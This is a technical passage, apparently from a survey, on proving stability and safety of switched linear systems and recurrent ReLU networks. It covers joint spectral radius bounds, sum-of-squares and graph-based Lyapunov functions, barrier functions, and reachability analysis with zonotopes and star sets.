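In the example, the body is the square, the ellipsoid is the unit circle, and the circle just reaches the square's corners when enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

*Approximation of the joint spectral radius using sum of squares*, by Pablo Parrilo and Ali Jadbabaie, proves that $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of modes, can replace $\sqrt n$. With two modes, the quadratic bound is therefore at most 41 per cent too high in any dimension. With a 16-dimensional state and thousands of tokens, each with its own matrix, $\sqrt n$ is the smaller factor, so the bound is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 4.

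### Polynomials of higher degree

Parrilo and Jadbabaie replace the quadratic function with a polynomial $p$ in which every term has the same even degree $2d$. If $p$ is positive away from zero and $p(A_i h) \le \gamma^{2d} p(h)$ for every mode $i$ and state $h$, the JSR is at most $\gamma$.

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard for degree four and above. The method therefore requires $p(h)$ and every difference $\gamma^{2d}p(h) - p(A_i h)$ to be a *sum of squares* of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition than never being negative. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $z^{\top} Q z$, where $z$ lists all products of $d$ entries of the state and $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues. The search for $Q$ is again a semidefinite program with bisection over $\gamma$.

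For the copying pair above, $p(h) = h_1^4 + h_2^4$ is enough. Applying $A_1$ changes its value to $2 \times 0.8^4 h_1^4 \approx 0.819 h_1^4$. If $\gamma^4 = 2 \times 0.8^4$, then $\gamma^4 p(h) - p(A_1 h) \approx 0.819 h_2^4$, which is a square. The same argument works for $A_2$ with $h_1$ and $h_2$ swapped. The pair is stable because the rate $\gamma \approx 0.819^{1/4} \approx 0.951$ is below 1.

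The paper has a sharper quartic for this pair:

$$V(h) = (h_1^2 - h_2^2)^2 + \varepsilon (h_1^2 + h_2^2)^2 .$$

Both modes send every state to a diagonal, where the first term is zero. The rate is $0.8(1+\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, or 0.802 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and it approaches the JSR as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

This function is less useful once the model receives inputs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the region $V \le 1$ reaches $(2.24, 2.24)$ along the diagonals but only about 1 along the axes. The region is not convex, so the fourth root of $V$ is not a norm, and the formula $b/(1-\gamma)$ for the radius no longer applies. *Polynomial Norms* (Ahmadi, de Klerk and Hall, 2017) adds a convexity condition that a semidefinite program can also enforce. The fourth root of a convex, positive quartic form is a norm. For example, $h_1^4 + h_2^4$ gives a radius of about $21b$, compared with $5b$ for the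 box. The paper also shows that a system is stable if and only if some polynomial norm contracts under every mode, but the degree may have to be high. For one pair of $2 \times 2$ matrices, the program was infeasible at degrees 2 and 4 and succeeded at degree 6.

Higher degrees guarantee tighter bounds. For two modes, the bound is at most 19 per cent too high at degree 4, 9 per cent at degree 8 and 4.4 per cent at degree 16. The actual error can be much smaller. For three random $4 \times 4$ matrices, Parrilo and Jadbabaie obtained a quadratic bound of 9.761 and a quartic bound of 8.92, while a product of two modes gave a lower bound of 8.915 on the JSR.

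The drawback is the amount of computation, which they estimate grows as $M n^{6d}$ for a fixed degree. Doubling the dimension of the state multiplies the computation by 64 for a quadratic function and by 4,096 for a quartic. They call the estimate coarse because solvers that exploit the structure of the problem can do better.

### Several functions on a graph

Instead of one complicated function, we can use several simple ones and choose between them according to the modes. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov Functions*, organise the functions as a graph. Each node $a$ has its own function $V_a$. An arrow from $a$ to $b$ with label $i$ stands for the inequality

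$$V_b(A_i h) \le \gamma^2\, V_a(h)$$

for every state, where the exponent 2 is right for quadratic functions. The graph is *path-complete* if every finite sequence of modes labels some path through it. For any switching signal we can then follow such a path and multiply the inequalities along it, so after $t$ steps the last function is at most $\gamma^{2t}$ times the first. Because there are finitely many functions, all quadratic and positive, they differ from one another by at most a constant factor. The JSR is therefore at most $\gamma$. A common Lyapunov function is the special case of one node with a loop for every mode.

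Two nodes are enough for the copying pair. Let node 1 mean that mode 1 comes next and node 2 that mode 2 comes next. Two arrows with label 1 leave node 1, one back to itself and one to node 2, and two arrows with label 2 leave node 2 in the same way. Any sequence of modes fits, since we can always move to the node that matches the next mode. For a small positive $\delta$, choose

$$V_1(h) = h_1^2 + \delta h_2^2, \qquad V_2(h) = \delta h_1^2 + h_2^2 .$$

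Mode 1 uses only the first entry of the state, so $V_1$ gives the second entry almost no weight. After mode 1 the state is $0.8(h_1, h_1)$, and both functions equal $0.64(1+\delta)h_1^2$, which is at most $0.64(1+\delta)V_1(h)$. The calculation for mode 2 is the same with the entries swapped, so all four inequalities hold with $\gamma = 0.8\sqrt{1+\delta}$, or 0.804 for $\delta = 0.01$.

The larger of $V_1$ and $V_2$ is itself a common Lyapunov function. Its square root is a norm whose unit ball is the overlap of two long ellipses at right angles, and this overlap approaches the box as $\delta$ shrinks. The radius formula therefore applies and gives about $5.1b$. Earlier methods searched directly for a Lyapunov function that is the maximum of several quadratic functions, but Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the conditions then contain products of unknowns and are not convex. Fixing the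 graph first leaves only LMIs.

If the nodes record the next $\ell$ modes instead of one, the graph has $M^{\ell}$ nodes. These graphs, and their mirror images that record the last $\ell$ modes, are *De Bruijn graphs*. Their bounds converge to the JSR as $\ell$ grows, but the size of the graph soon becomes a problem. With six modes and $\ell = 5$, there are 7,776 nodes and 46,656 inequalities.

### Choosing the graph automatically

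Most of those nodes are often unnecessary. The method of Ninite and Jungers, published in 2026, adds nodes only where the current graph limits the bound. It starts by solving the semidefinite program for a small path-complete graph, then marks the *tight* arrows, those whose inequality holds with equality for some non-zero state. It picks the node with the most tight outgoing arrows and splits it into one copy for each node its arrows lead to. Each copy has its own function and keeps only the arrows to that node. Splitting preserves path-completeness and never makes the bound worse. Splitting a node with at most one tight outgoing arrow cannot improve the bound.

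We can therefore stop when no node has more than one tight outgoing arrow, because the bound then equals the JSR. In that case, the tight arrows form cycles that share no nodes, and the product of the modes around one of these cycles grows at exactly the rate of the bound.

Ninite and Jungers tested the method on 500 random systems, each with six $2\times2$ matrices. The method's graph was never larger than the De Bruijn graph that gave the same bound, and in 46 cases it was smaller. In the most extreme case, it needed 36 nodes instead of 7,776. The largest difference in running time was 10.5 seconds for the new method against 2,165 seconds for the De Bruijn graph. For most of the 500 systems, a small De Bruijn graph was enough, and the new method was slightly slower. On a harder system with ten modes, the new method reached a bound of 2.564 with 73 nodes, while the De Bruijn graphs had reached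 only 2.587 with 1,000 nodes when a 30-minute limit expired.

There is no proof that the method stops or that its bounds converge. Its stopping test also assumes that some set of functions attains the best bound, and this assumption fails for the copying pair on the two-node graph. The bound for that pair approaches 0.8 as $\delta$ shrinks, but at $\delta = 0$ the functions are no longer positive for every non-zero state. The 500 test systems had two-dimensional states, so they are evidence that the method can handle more modes, but not that it can handle larger states.

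### ReLU constraints instead of a list of modes

All the families so far need at least one inequality per mode, and a ReLU network with $n$ units can have $2^n$ modes. The quadratic constraints described earlier avoid listing the modes. With no external input, let $v = Wh$ be the pre-activations and $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ the next state. Since $w_i(v_i - w_i) = 0$ for every unit, adding any multiple of these expressions to the Lyapunov inequality does not change it for the real network. If the new inequality holds for all $h$ and $w$, including pairs the network never produces, then the original inequality holds for the network.

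Take the two-unit network from earlier, with $v_1 = -2h_2$ and $v_2 = 0.4h_1$, and try $V(h) = h_1^2 + 5h_2^2$. Adding $2w_1(v_1 - w_1)$ and $10w_2(v_2 - w_2)$ gives

$$V(w) - 0.8V(h) + 2w_1(v_1-w_1) + 10w_2(v_2-w_2) = -(w_1+2h_2)^2 - 5(w_2-0.4h_1)^2 .$$

The right side is never positive and the added terms are zero, so $V$ at each step is at most 0.8 times its previous value. Taking the square root gives a contraction rate of 0.894, the same as before. This method needs one inequality instead of a check of four modes, and for $n$ units it would still need a single LMI, in $2n$ variables.

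Larger networks often need more constraints to get a useful bound. Since $w_i$ and $w_i - v_i$ are never negative, neither are products of these terms. Vahedi Noori and colleagues combine the products using a *copositive* matrix, one whose quadratic form is non-negative for every vector without negative entries. Testing for copositivity is co-NP-complete, so they use a sufficient condition that an LMI can express. They require the matrix to be the sum of one without negative eigenvalues and one without negative entries. This condition is equivalent to copositivity for matrices with up to four rows, but it excludes some larger copositive matrices.

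The complete set of constraints from Vahedi Noori and colleagues needs one copositivity condition for each activation pattern, but a subset that takes less computation needs only one condition in total, of size $2n$. On a network with four ReLU units, the complete set gave a better bound than the subset. They also prove that the subset already implies the widely used constraints on the slope of ReLU, so adding those constraints to it cannot improve the bound.

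The same program can handle inputs. For a run that starts at zero, it bounds the total squared size of the outputs by a multiple of the total squared size of the inputs. It also guarantees decay to zero when there are no inputs.

### Learning the function and verifying it

The box we used for the copying pair is a level set of a *polytopic* function, one whose level sets have flat sides. If we fix the directions of the sides, finding their best distances from zero is easy. Optimising the directions as well introduces products of unknowns, which make the problem non-convex. A ReLU network without biases also computes a function with flat-sided level sets, so we can also search for a Lyapunov function by training one.

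Debauche and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on states sampled from the unit sphere. The training loss was the largest ratio $V(A_i h)/V(h)$ over all samples and modes. This loss would be an upper bound on the JSR if no state had a larger ratio, but states between the samples can have one.

One of their tests used an eight-dimensional version of the copying pair without the factor 0.8. Each of its eight modes copies one entry into every position, and all but one of the modes flip a sign. The JSR is exactly 1. The quadratic bound was 2.43 and took about 2.5 seconds, while the quartic bound was 1.0006 and took about 258 seconds. The networks were slightly slower than the quartic bound and often returned values below 1, which cannot be valid upper bounds. The largest-entry norm gives exactly 1 without any solver, because no mode can increase the largest entry.

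*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Stability Certificates for Linear Switched Systems using ReLU Neural Networks* (Debauche, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) added a verifier. After each round of training, an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers can be true, searches for a state that violates the claimed inequality. It only has to search the surface of a box, since scaling a state up or down does not change the ratio. If it finds such a state, that state joins the training samples and training resumes. If it proves that none exists, the bound is valid. The table shows the tightest verified bound for each test system.

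| Dimension | Modes | JSR | Quadratic bound | Verified neural bound | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.688 | 9.587 | 8.709 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.534 | 4.779 | 4.537 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.951 | 1.017 | 0.99 | 46 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.94 | 223 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for the run times. The network proved stability for the two-mode, three-dimensional system, where the quadratic test could not. The network's advantage over polynomials is smaller. For the first system, the 2023 paper reports a quartic bound of 8.720 after 1.5 seconds, only slightly worse than the network's 8.709.

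Verification takes most of the time as the dimension rises. Training accounted for 16 of the 19 time units on the first system but only 15 of 223 on the last. If the solver runs out of time, a fallback still gives a valid bound. It divides each sampled state by the network's value there, takes the results as the corners of a polytope, and uses linear programs to compute the bound given by that polytope's norm. For the system with a JSR of 0.951, the fallback gave 0.999 in one run and 1.005 in another, so only the first run proved stability.

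Learned Lyapunov functions have been verified in two and three dimensions. That is weak support for using them on linear modes, because the polytope algorithm finds the exact JSR of random pairs of matrices in dimension 10 within seconds. They could be more useful for nonlinear modes, where the semidefinite programs above do not apply directly.

### When to change the family

The quadratic program comes after the quick norm tests on single modes. If its bound $\gamma_Q$ is below 1, the system is stable. If $\gamma_Q$ is at least the smaller of $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt M$, the guarantee above implies that the JSR is at least 1, so the system is not stable under arbitrary switching.

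Between those values, polynomials suit small states with many modes, and graphs suit larger states with few modes. A quartic needs only one condition per mode, but each condition involves a matrix with $n(n+1)/2$ rows, which is 136 for a 16-dimensional state and 2,080 for a 64-dimensional one. A graph that looks one mode ahead keeps the matrices at $n$ rows but needs $M^2$ conditions for $M$ modes, or 2,500 for 50 modes. A ReLU network with more than about ten units usually has too many modes for either, and quadratic constraints are the better choice. A learned function is worth trying in two or three dimensions when the other families have failed.

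An infeasible program proves that the chosen family contains no function with the tested rate, though another family might. For a list of matrices, infeasibility also gives a lower bound on the JSR. If the quadratic program for two modes is infeasible at $\gamma = 1$, the JSR is at least $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, and infeasibility at degree 4 raises this bound to 0.841. For the copying pair, the quadratic program is infeasible at every rate below 1.131, which gives a lower bound of 0.8, the exact JSR. When a program with ReLU constraints is infeasible, the constraints themselves may be too loose, and there is no such bound. Rounding errors can also make a solver return the wrong answer close to the best rate.

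Failures at $\gamma = 1$ can never prove instability at any degree, because the lower bounds they give stay below 1, so it helps to search for fast-growing products at the same time. If the JSR is above 1, that search will eventually find a product that proves it. If the JSR is below 1, a polynomial of high enough degree will prove it, but no formula in $n$ and $M$ gives the required degree in advance. Both searches can run forever only if the JSR is exactly 1.

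## Using where each mode applies: reachability and invariant sets

The methods so far mostly allow any mode to follow any other. In a ReLU network, the state helps determine which units are active, so many sequences of modes can never occur. A network with such *state-dependent switching* can be stable even when its joint spectral radius (JSR) is above 1. To prove stability in that case, we have to track where the state is.

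### A stable network that fails the JSR test

Take the two-unit network $h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh)$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Applying $W$ twice multiplies every state by $-1.6$, so the spectral radius of $W$ is $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.265$. The matrix of absolute values, $|W|$, has the same spectral radius, so the JSR of the mode matrices is exactly $\sqrt{1.6}$. Under arbitrary switching, the state could grow by about 26 per cent per step.

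The real network sends every state to zero within three steps:

| Where the state lies | Active units | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 > 0,\ h_2 < 0$ | both | $(-2h_2,\ 0.8h_1)$, both entries positive |
| $h_1 > 0,\ h_2 \ge 0$ | second only | $(0,\ 0.8h_1)$ |
| $h_1 \le 0,\ h_2 < 0$ | first only | $(-2h_2,\ 0)$ |
| $h_1 \le 0,\ h_2 \ge 0$ | none | $(0,\ 0)$ |

The growing mode, in which both units are active, applies only when $h_2$ is negative. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this mode can act only at the first step. For example, the state $(1,-1)$ goes to $(2, 0.8)$, then to $(0, 1.6)$, then to zero.

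No quadratic Lyapunov function can prove this, even if we know the regions exactly. Suppose $V(h) = ah_1^2 + 2ch_1h_2 + bh_2^2$. The network sends $(0,-1)$ to $(2,0)$, which requires $4a < b$, and $(1,0)$ to $(0,0.8)$, which requires $0.64b < a$. Together these give $2.56a < a$, which is impossible for positive $a$. The proof fails because $V$ has the same value at $h$ and $-h$, while the network acts very differently on $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$.

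Quadratic constraints that describe one step of the ReLU therefore cannot help if $V$ is a quadratic function of the current state alone. *Dynamic* constraints also use information from other time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* derives them for single ReLU units, and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends them to whole layers. Another approach uses a different function in each region.

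### One Lyapunov function per region

Suppose mode $i$ applies in region $X_i$. A *piecewise Lyapunov function* has a separate piece $V_i$ for each region, and each piece is positive away from zero. Let $X_{ij}$ be the set of states in $X_i$ whose next state lies in $X_j$. The pieces must satisfy

$$V_j(A_i h) \le \gamma V_i(h) \qquad \text{for every } h \in X_{ij},$$

with $\gamma < 1$. If $X_{ij}$ is empty, the transition cannot occur and imposes no condition.

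For the two-unit network, let $V$ be continuous and linear on each quadrant. Its values at four states then determine it everywhere. Call them $a$ at $(1,0)$, $b$ at $(0,1)$, $c$ at $(-1,0)$ and $d$ at $(0,-1)$. The network sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,0.8)$, $(0,-1)$ to $(2,0)$ and the other two states to zero. Each quadrant maps into a single quadrant, so it is enough to check these four states:

$$0.8\,b \le \gamma a, \qquad 2a \le \gamma d .$$

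For a fixed $\gamma$, this is a *linear program*, a problem with only linear conditions on the unknowns. With $\gamma = 0.5$, one solution is $b = c = 1$, $a = 1.6$ and $d = 6.4$. Along the path from $(1,-1)$, $V$ falls from 8 to 4, then 1.6, then zero. The same function would fail if $W$ could act anywhere, because applying $W$ to $(1,1)$ would give $(-2, 0.8)$ and raise $V$ from 2.6 to 2.8. The network never applies $W$ at that point.

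Quadratic pieces $V_i(h) = h^{\top}P_i h$ lead to a semidefinite program instead. Suppose the inequalities $F_{ij}h \ge 0$ describe $X_{ij}$. The program looks for matrices $P_i$ and symmetric matrices $U_{ij}$ with no negative entries such that

$$A_i^{\top} P_j A_i + F_{ij}^{\top} U_{ij} F_{ij} \preceq \gamma^2 P_i .$$

For any state $h$ in $X_{ij}$, the term with $U_{ij}$ is at least zero, so $V_j(A_i h) \le \gamma^2 V_i(h)$. Outside $X_{ij}$, where the transition cannot happen, the term can be negative, which relaxes the condition. A similar term lets each $V_i$ be negative outside its own region.

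### Two modes with no common Lyapunov function

State-dependent switching can also mean that the state determines where a change of mode is allowed, without forcing it. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, study this case. One of their examples has two modes in continuous time, where the matrix gives the state's rate of change:

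$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -2 \\ 1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -1 \\ 2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Each mode alone makes the state spiral into zero along an ellipse-like path, but under arbitrary switching the state can grow without bound. If mode 2 acts while the state moves from the horizontal axis to the vertical one, and mode 1 acts while it moves from the vertical axis to the horizontal one, the state grows by about 13 per cent per quarter turn. Therefore, no common Lyapunov function can exist.

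Huang and colleagues let the system switch from mode 1 to mode 2 only in a small square around $(0,-2)$, and back only in a small square around $(2,0)$. They train one neural network per mode. Each network's output must fall while its mode is active, and must be lower than the output of the old mode's network wherever the system may switch into its mode. A solver checked these conditions within radius 6, excluding a ball of radius 0.5 around zero, and found no violation. By itself, this check does not establish what happens inside the ball.

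Two quadratic functions prove more for this example:

$$V_1(h) = h_1^2 + 2h_2^2, \qquad V_2(h) = 2h_1^2 + h_2^2 .$$

While its own mode is active, each function falls at a rate of 0.4 times its value. Near $(0,-2)$, $V_1 - V_2 = h_2^2 - h_1^2 > 0$, so changing to mode 2 lowers the value. Near $(2,0)$ the difference is negative, so changing back to mode 1 lowers it too. Every state therefore decays to zero, with no excluded ball and no limit on the starting radius.

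Huang and colleagues also give a discrete-time example with three modes, but it is a weaker test of the method. All three matrices have Euclidean norm below 0.83, so Euclidean length is already a common Lyapunov function.

### Barrier functions

When a bias or inputs keep the state from settling at zero, we can use a *barrier function* $g$ to prove that it stays inside a region. The function is at least zero inside the region and negative outside. In discrete time, the region is invariant if

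$$g(h') \ge \lambda\, g(h)$$

at every step for some $\lambda \ge 0$, because a non-negative value can then never be followed by a negative one.

Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, search for a barrier function with one affine piece per region, in continuous time. Their linear program needs conditions only at the corners of the regions:

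- Neighbouring pieces agree at shared corners, which makes $g$ continuous.
- $g$ is negative on the outer edge of the domain, so the invariant set lies inside it.
- The rate of change of $g$ plus a constant $\alpha$ times $g$ is positive.

The program allows violations of the edge condition but penalizes them. If the best solution still violates it, the algorithm has not found a valid barrier, so it divides the regions where the violations occur and tries again. A follow-up paper, *Replacing K∞ Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2025), solves the program for several values of $\alpha$ and takes the union of the resulting sets. The union is invariant because a state that starts in one of the sets stays in that set. This argument also holds in discrete time.

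Other continuous-time shortcuts do not carry over to discrete time. A continuous path can leave a region only by crossing its boundary, so checking the boundary is enough. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, therefore test only the pieces of a ReLU barrier that the region's boundary passes through. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, train the barrier network to have fewer such pieces.

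A recurrent model updates in discrete steps, so its state can jump out of a region from the middle. For example, the update $h' = 2 - 3|h|$ sends both endpoints of $[-1, 1]$ to $-1$, which is inside the interval, but sends 0 to 2, which is outside. A discrete-time check must therefore cover the whole region, not just its boundary. If the update and $g$ are both piecewise affine, checking the corners of each bounded set $X_{ij}$ is enough.

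### Following a set of states forward

*Forward reachability* follows every state the network could be in, without first choosing a Lyapunov or barrier function. For a network $h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + Ux + b)$, one step works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Multiply the set by $W$ and shift it by $b$.
3. Add every possible input contribution $Ux$.
4. Find the range of each unit's sum. If the range does not cross zero, the unit is on or off for the whole set.
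5. If the range does cross zero, the unit is *unstable*. Either split the set into a part where the unit is on and a part where it is off, or replace the ReLU with a larger set that is easier to handle.

The usual replacement is a triangle. If an unstable unit's sum $v$ lies between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le \frac{\beta(v - \alpha)}{\beta - \alpha} .$$

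The triangle also contains outputs the unit cannot produce, so a failed proof is inconclusive.

For the two-unit network, plain boxes are enough. Let each entry of the starting state lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the input add between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to each sum.

| Step | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-1$ to $1$ | $-1$ to $1$ |
| 1 | 0 to 2.1 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1.78 |
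| 3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.18 |

### From a few steps to every step

The last two rows of the table are the same, which proves that $0 \le h_1 \le 0.1$ and $0 \le h_2 \le 0.18$ from step 3 onwards, for inputs of any length.

The sets do not have to repeat exactly. Let $S_0, S_1, \dots$ be the computed sets, where $S_{t+1}$ contains every state that can follow a state in $S_t$. Suppose $S_k$ lies inside an earlier set $S_j$, and let

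$$U = S_j \cup S_{j+1} \cup \dots \cup S_{k-1} .$$

A state in any of these sets moves to the next set in the list, and from $S_{k-1}$ it moves into $S_k$, which lies inside $S_j$. So the state never leaves $U$, and $U$ is an invariant set. The proof also works when the computed sets are larger than the true ones, and when the input changes at every step within its allowed range. In the table, the box at step 3 lies inside the starting box, so the first three boxes contain every future state, with $h_1$ at most 2.1 and $h_2$ at most 1.78.

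The sets must include everything the model carries from one step to the next. If an agent has a position and a hidden memory, returning to an earlier range of positions is not enough to bound its future behaviour, because its memory may be different and lead it to new positions.

### How to represent the sets

A box stores only a range for each entry, so it takes little memory, but it loses any relation between entries. If two entries are always equal, for example, a box that contains them also contains states where they differ.

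A *zonotope* keeps linear relations between coordinates. It is the set of points $c + G\xi$, where each entry of $\xi$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the columns of $G$ are its *generators*. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix changes only $c$ and $G$, so the result is exact. Splitting is harder because a piece of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope. The standard relaxation encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle relaxation.

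A *star set* replaces the limits on $\xi$ with any list of linear inequalities. This suits ReLU networks because, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) shows, cutting a star with a flat boundary adds one inequality on the coefficients, and the cut star is empty exactly when the inequalities have no solution. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool, adds that stars preserve the relation between a controller's output and the state of the system it controls, because both depend on the same coefficients. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) compares three star methods in the same tool. The exact method is often infeasible for very large networks, the approximate method takes less computation, and the relaxed method has a setting that allows still larger sets.

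A *hybrid zonotope* also has coefficients that must be either $-1$ or $1$, and linear equations that link the coefficients. The binary coefficients can record whether each unit is on or off, so one hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces.

| Representation | Matrix multiplication | ReLU | Growth per unstable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | loses relations | exact for a box | none |
| Zonotope | exact | parallelogram | 1 generator |
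| Star, approximate | exact | triangle | 1 variable, 3 inequalities |
| Star, exact | exact | exact | up to twice as many stars |
| Hybrid zonotope | exact | exact | 1 binary and 4 continuous variables, 3 equations |

A hybrid zonotope with 30 binary variables can compactly represent up to about a billion pieces, but checking whether it meets an unsafe region is still hard. The check requires solving a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables can take only two values, and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

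### When approximation errors prevent a proof

Boxes can grow even when the network contracts strongly. The earlier rotation matrix, with rows $(0.6, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.6)$, turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.849. With a bias of $(-2, 10)$, the network settles at $(10,10)$, where both units are on. A box that initially extends 1 in each direction from that point grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, because it has to enclose the rotated square. After ten steps it extends 6.2 in each direction, although the true states are within 0.2 of $(10,10)$ in each entry.

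A zonotope follows the rotation exactly. After two steps, the set is a square that extends 0.72 in each direction. This square lies inside the starting box, which completes the proof. The proof still holds if each input adds at most 0.127 to each entry.

Relaxing the ReLU causes another kind of growth. Consider a single number with the update

$$h' = 2.5\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(h+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1) - 1\big) .$$

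This update multiplies $h$ by 2.5 when $h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and otherwise returns $2.5$ or $-2.5$. The next state therefore always lies between $-2.5$ and $2.5$. The table shows the bounds each method computes for starting states between $-3$ and $3$.

| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 7.5 | 18.8 | 28,610 |
| Zonotope | 5.8 | 9.6 | 105 |
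| Star with triangles | 4.2 | 5.5 | 36 |
| Exact | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the current limit is $r > 1$, the triangles give a next limit of $1.25(r + 1/r)$, so the sets grow by at least 25 per cent per step and never return inside an earlier set, however many steps we compute. Splitting at both units for a single step is enough to solve this, because it shows that the interval from $-3$ to $3$ maps into the interval from $-2.5$ to $2.5$.

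Exact computation can also fail. If the state approaches a limit more and more slowly, the computed sets may grow slightly at each step and never return inside an earlier one. Slightly enlarging the current set and testing whether the result is invariant can sometimes complete the proof, but no algorithm works for every piecewise-affine system.

### Searching backward from the unsafe region

*Backward reachability* starts with the unsafe states and asks which earlier states could lead to them. Suppose the two-unit network receives no input and is unsafe when $h_2 > 1.5$. One step earlier, the state must have had $0.8h_1 > 1.5$, or $h_1 > 1.875$. To produce that $h_1$, the state before it must have had $-2h_2 > 1.875$, or $h_2 < -0.9375$. No state can lead to a negative $h_2$, so the search ends. The starting states that are safe forever are exactly those with

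$$h_1 \le 1.875, \qquad -0.9375 \le h_2 \le 1.5 .$$

This is the largest invariant set within the safe region. A forward search from a chosen box can prove that the box is safe, but it doesn't show how much larger the box could be.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes to compute forward and backward reachable sets. They build a set that pairs each starting state with the state it leads to after $t$ steps. Restricting the starting states gives the forward set, and restricting the final states to the unsafe region gives the backward set. They generally prefer the forward search for proving safety because the starting set is usually much smaller than the full domain that a backward search has to cover. If the proof fails, the backward set helps find the starting states responsible.

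The main test is a control problem with two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 units imitates the carts, and another with 8 units imitates their controller. The analysis runs to step 5, with 0.1 seconds between steps. The number of unstable ReLU units rises from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5, so the exact final set can have up to $2^9 = 512$ pieces.

To limit the number of pieces, Zhang and Xu rank the unstable units across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, $-\alpha\beta/2$. They represent the units with the largest areas exactly and relax the rest. With two exact units instead of nine, there are at most four pieces. The total number of variables stays the same because relaxing a unit replaces its binary variable with a continuous one.

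The paper gives no running times, and it shows how tight the approximate sets are only in plots, where they contain the exact sets as they should. It proves safety only for a fixed number of steps. Extending the proof to all future steps would require a reachable set, covering the carts' states and the networks' hidden states together, that lies inside an earlier one.

### Enumerating the regions

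Constructing piecewise Lyapunov and barrier functions requires a list of the regions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds every region within a bounded domain. It starts in one region, crosses each flat side into the neighbouring region, and continues until it finds no new ones. Each layer divides the previous layer's regions into smaller ones, independently of each other, so many processor cores can work at once. The table compares the tool's running times, in seconds on a 64-core machine, with those of two earlier tools, RPM and Relucent.

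| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350 | 1,212 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 78 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940 |

Yarbrough and colleagues also train ReLU Lyapunov functions and test them region by region, in continuous time. Their largest system, a ten-dimensional epidemic model, had 107 regions and took 77 seconds. A four-dimensional robot arm with 3,010 regions took 3,194 seconds, while a three-dimensional system with 10,868 regions took 43 seconds. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to running time when the system being certified is strongly nonlinear. The tests leave out states within $10^{-6}$ of zero, because rounding errors make the conditions unreliable there.

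In *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) build the Lyapunov function directly from its linear pieces, as the difference between two maxima of linear functions. This form guarantees that the function is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease condition needs checking. It also lets the search add pieces without redesigning a neural network. This method, too, is for continuous time.

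The enumeration does not depend on time, so it also works for the update of a recurrent ReLU network. The Lyapunov test does not transfer as easily. In continuous time, the test only has to compare the direction of motion with the slope of the Lyapunov function, which is constant within each region. In discrete time, we also need to know which region the next state lands in, so one region may have to be divided into many sets $X_{ij}$.

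The number of regions is also an obstacle. A recurrent layer with 23 units and an invertible weight matrix has about 8.4 million activation patterns, which is more than the number of regions in the largest network in the table. A reachability calculation can first reduce this number. For example, if it proves that the state of a 100-unit layer stays in a box where only 10 units are unstable, at most 1,024 patterns remain.

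## What no algorithm can decide, and what costs too much

Any of the methods so far can stop without an answer. A longer search or a richer family of functions sometimes helps, but for several of the questions in earlier sections, no method can work on every input. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm always halts with the right answer. An undecidable question can still be easy to answer for some inputs, and a proof of undecidability does not show that any particular network is impossible to analyse.

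### Two questions about a pair of matrices

Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that two questions about a pair of square matrices with rational entries are undecidable:

- Is the joint spectral radius (JSR) at most 1?
- Do the norms of all products stay below some fixed limit?

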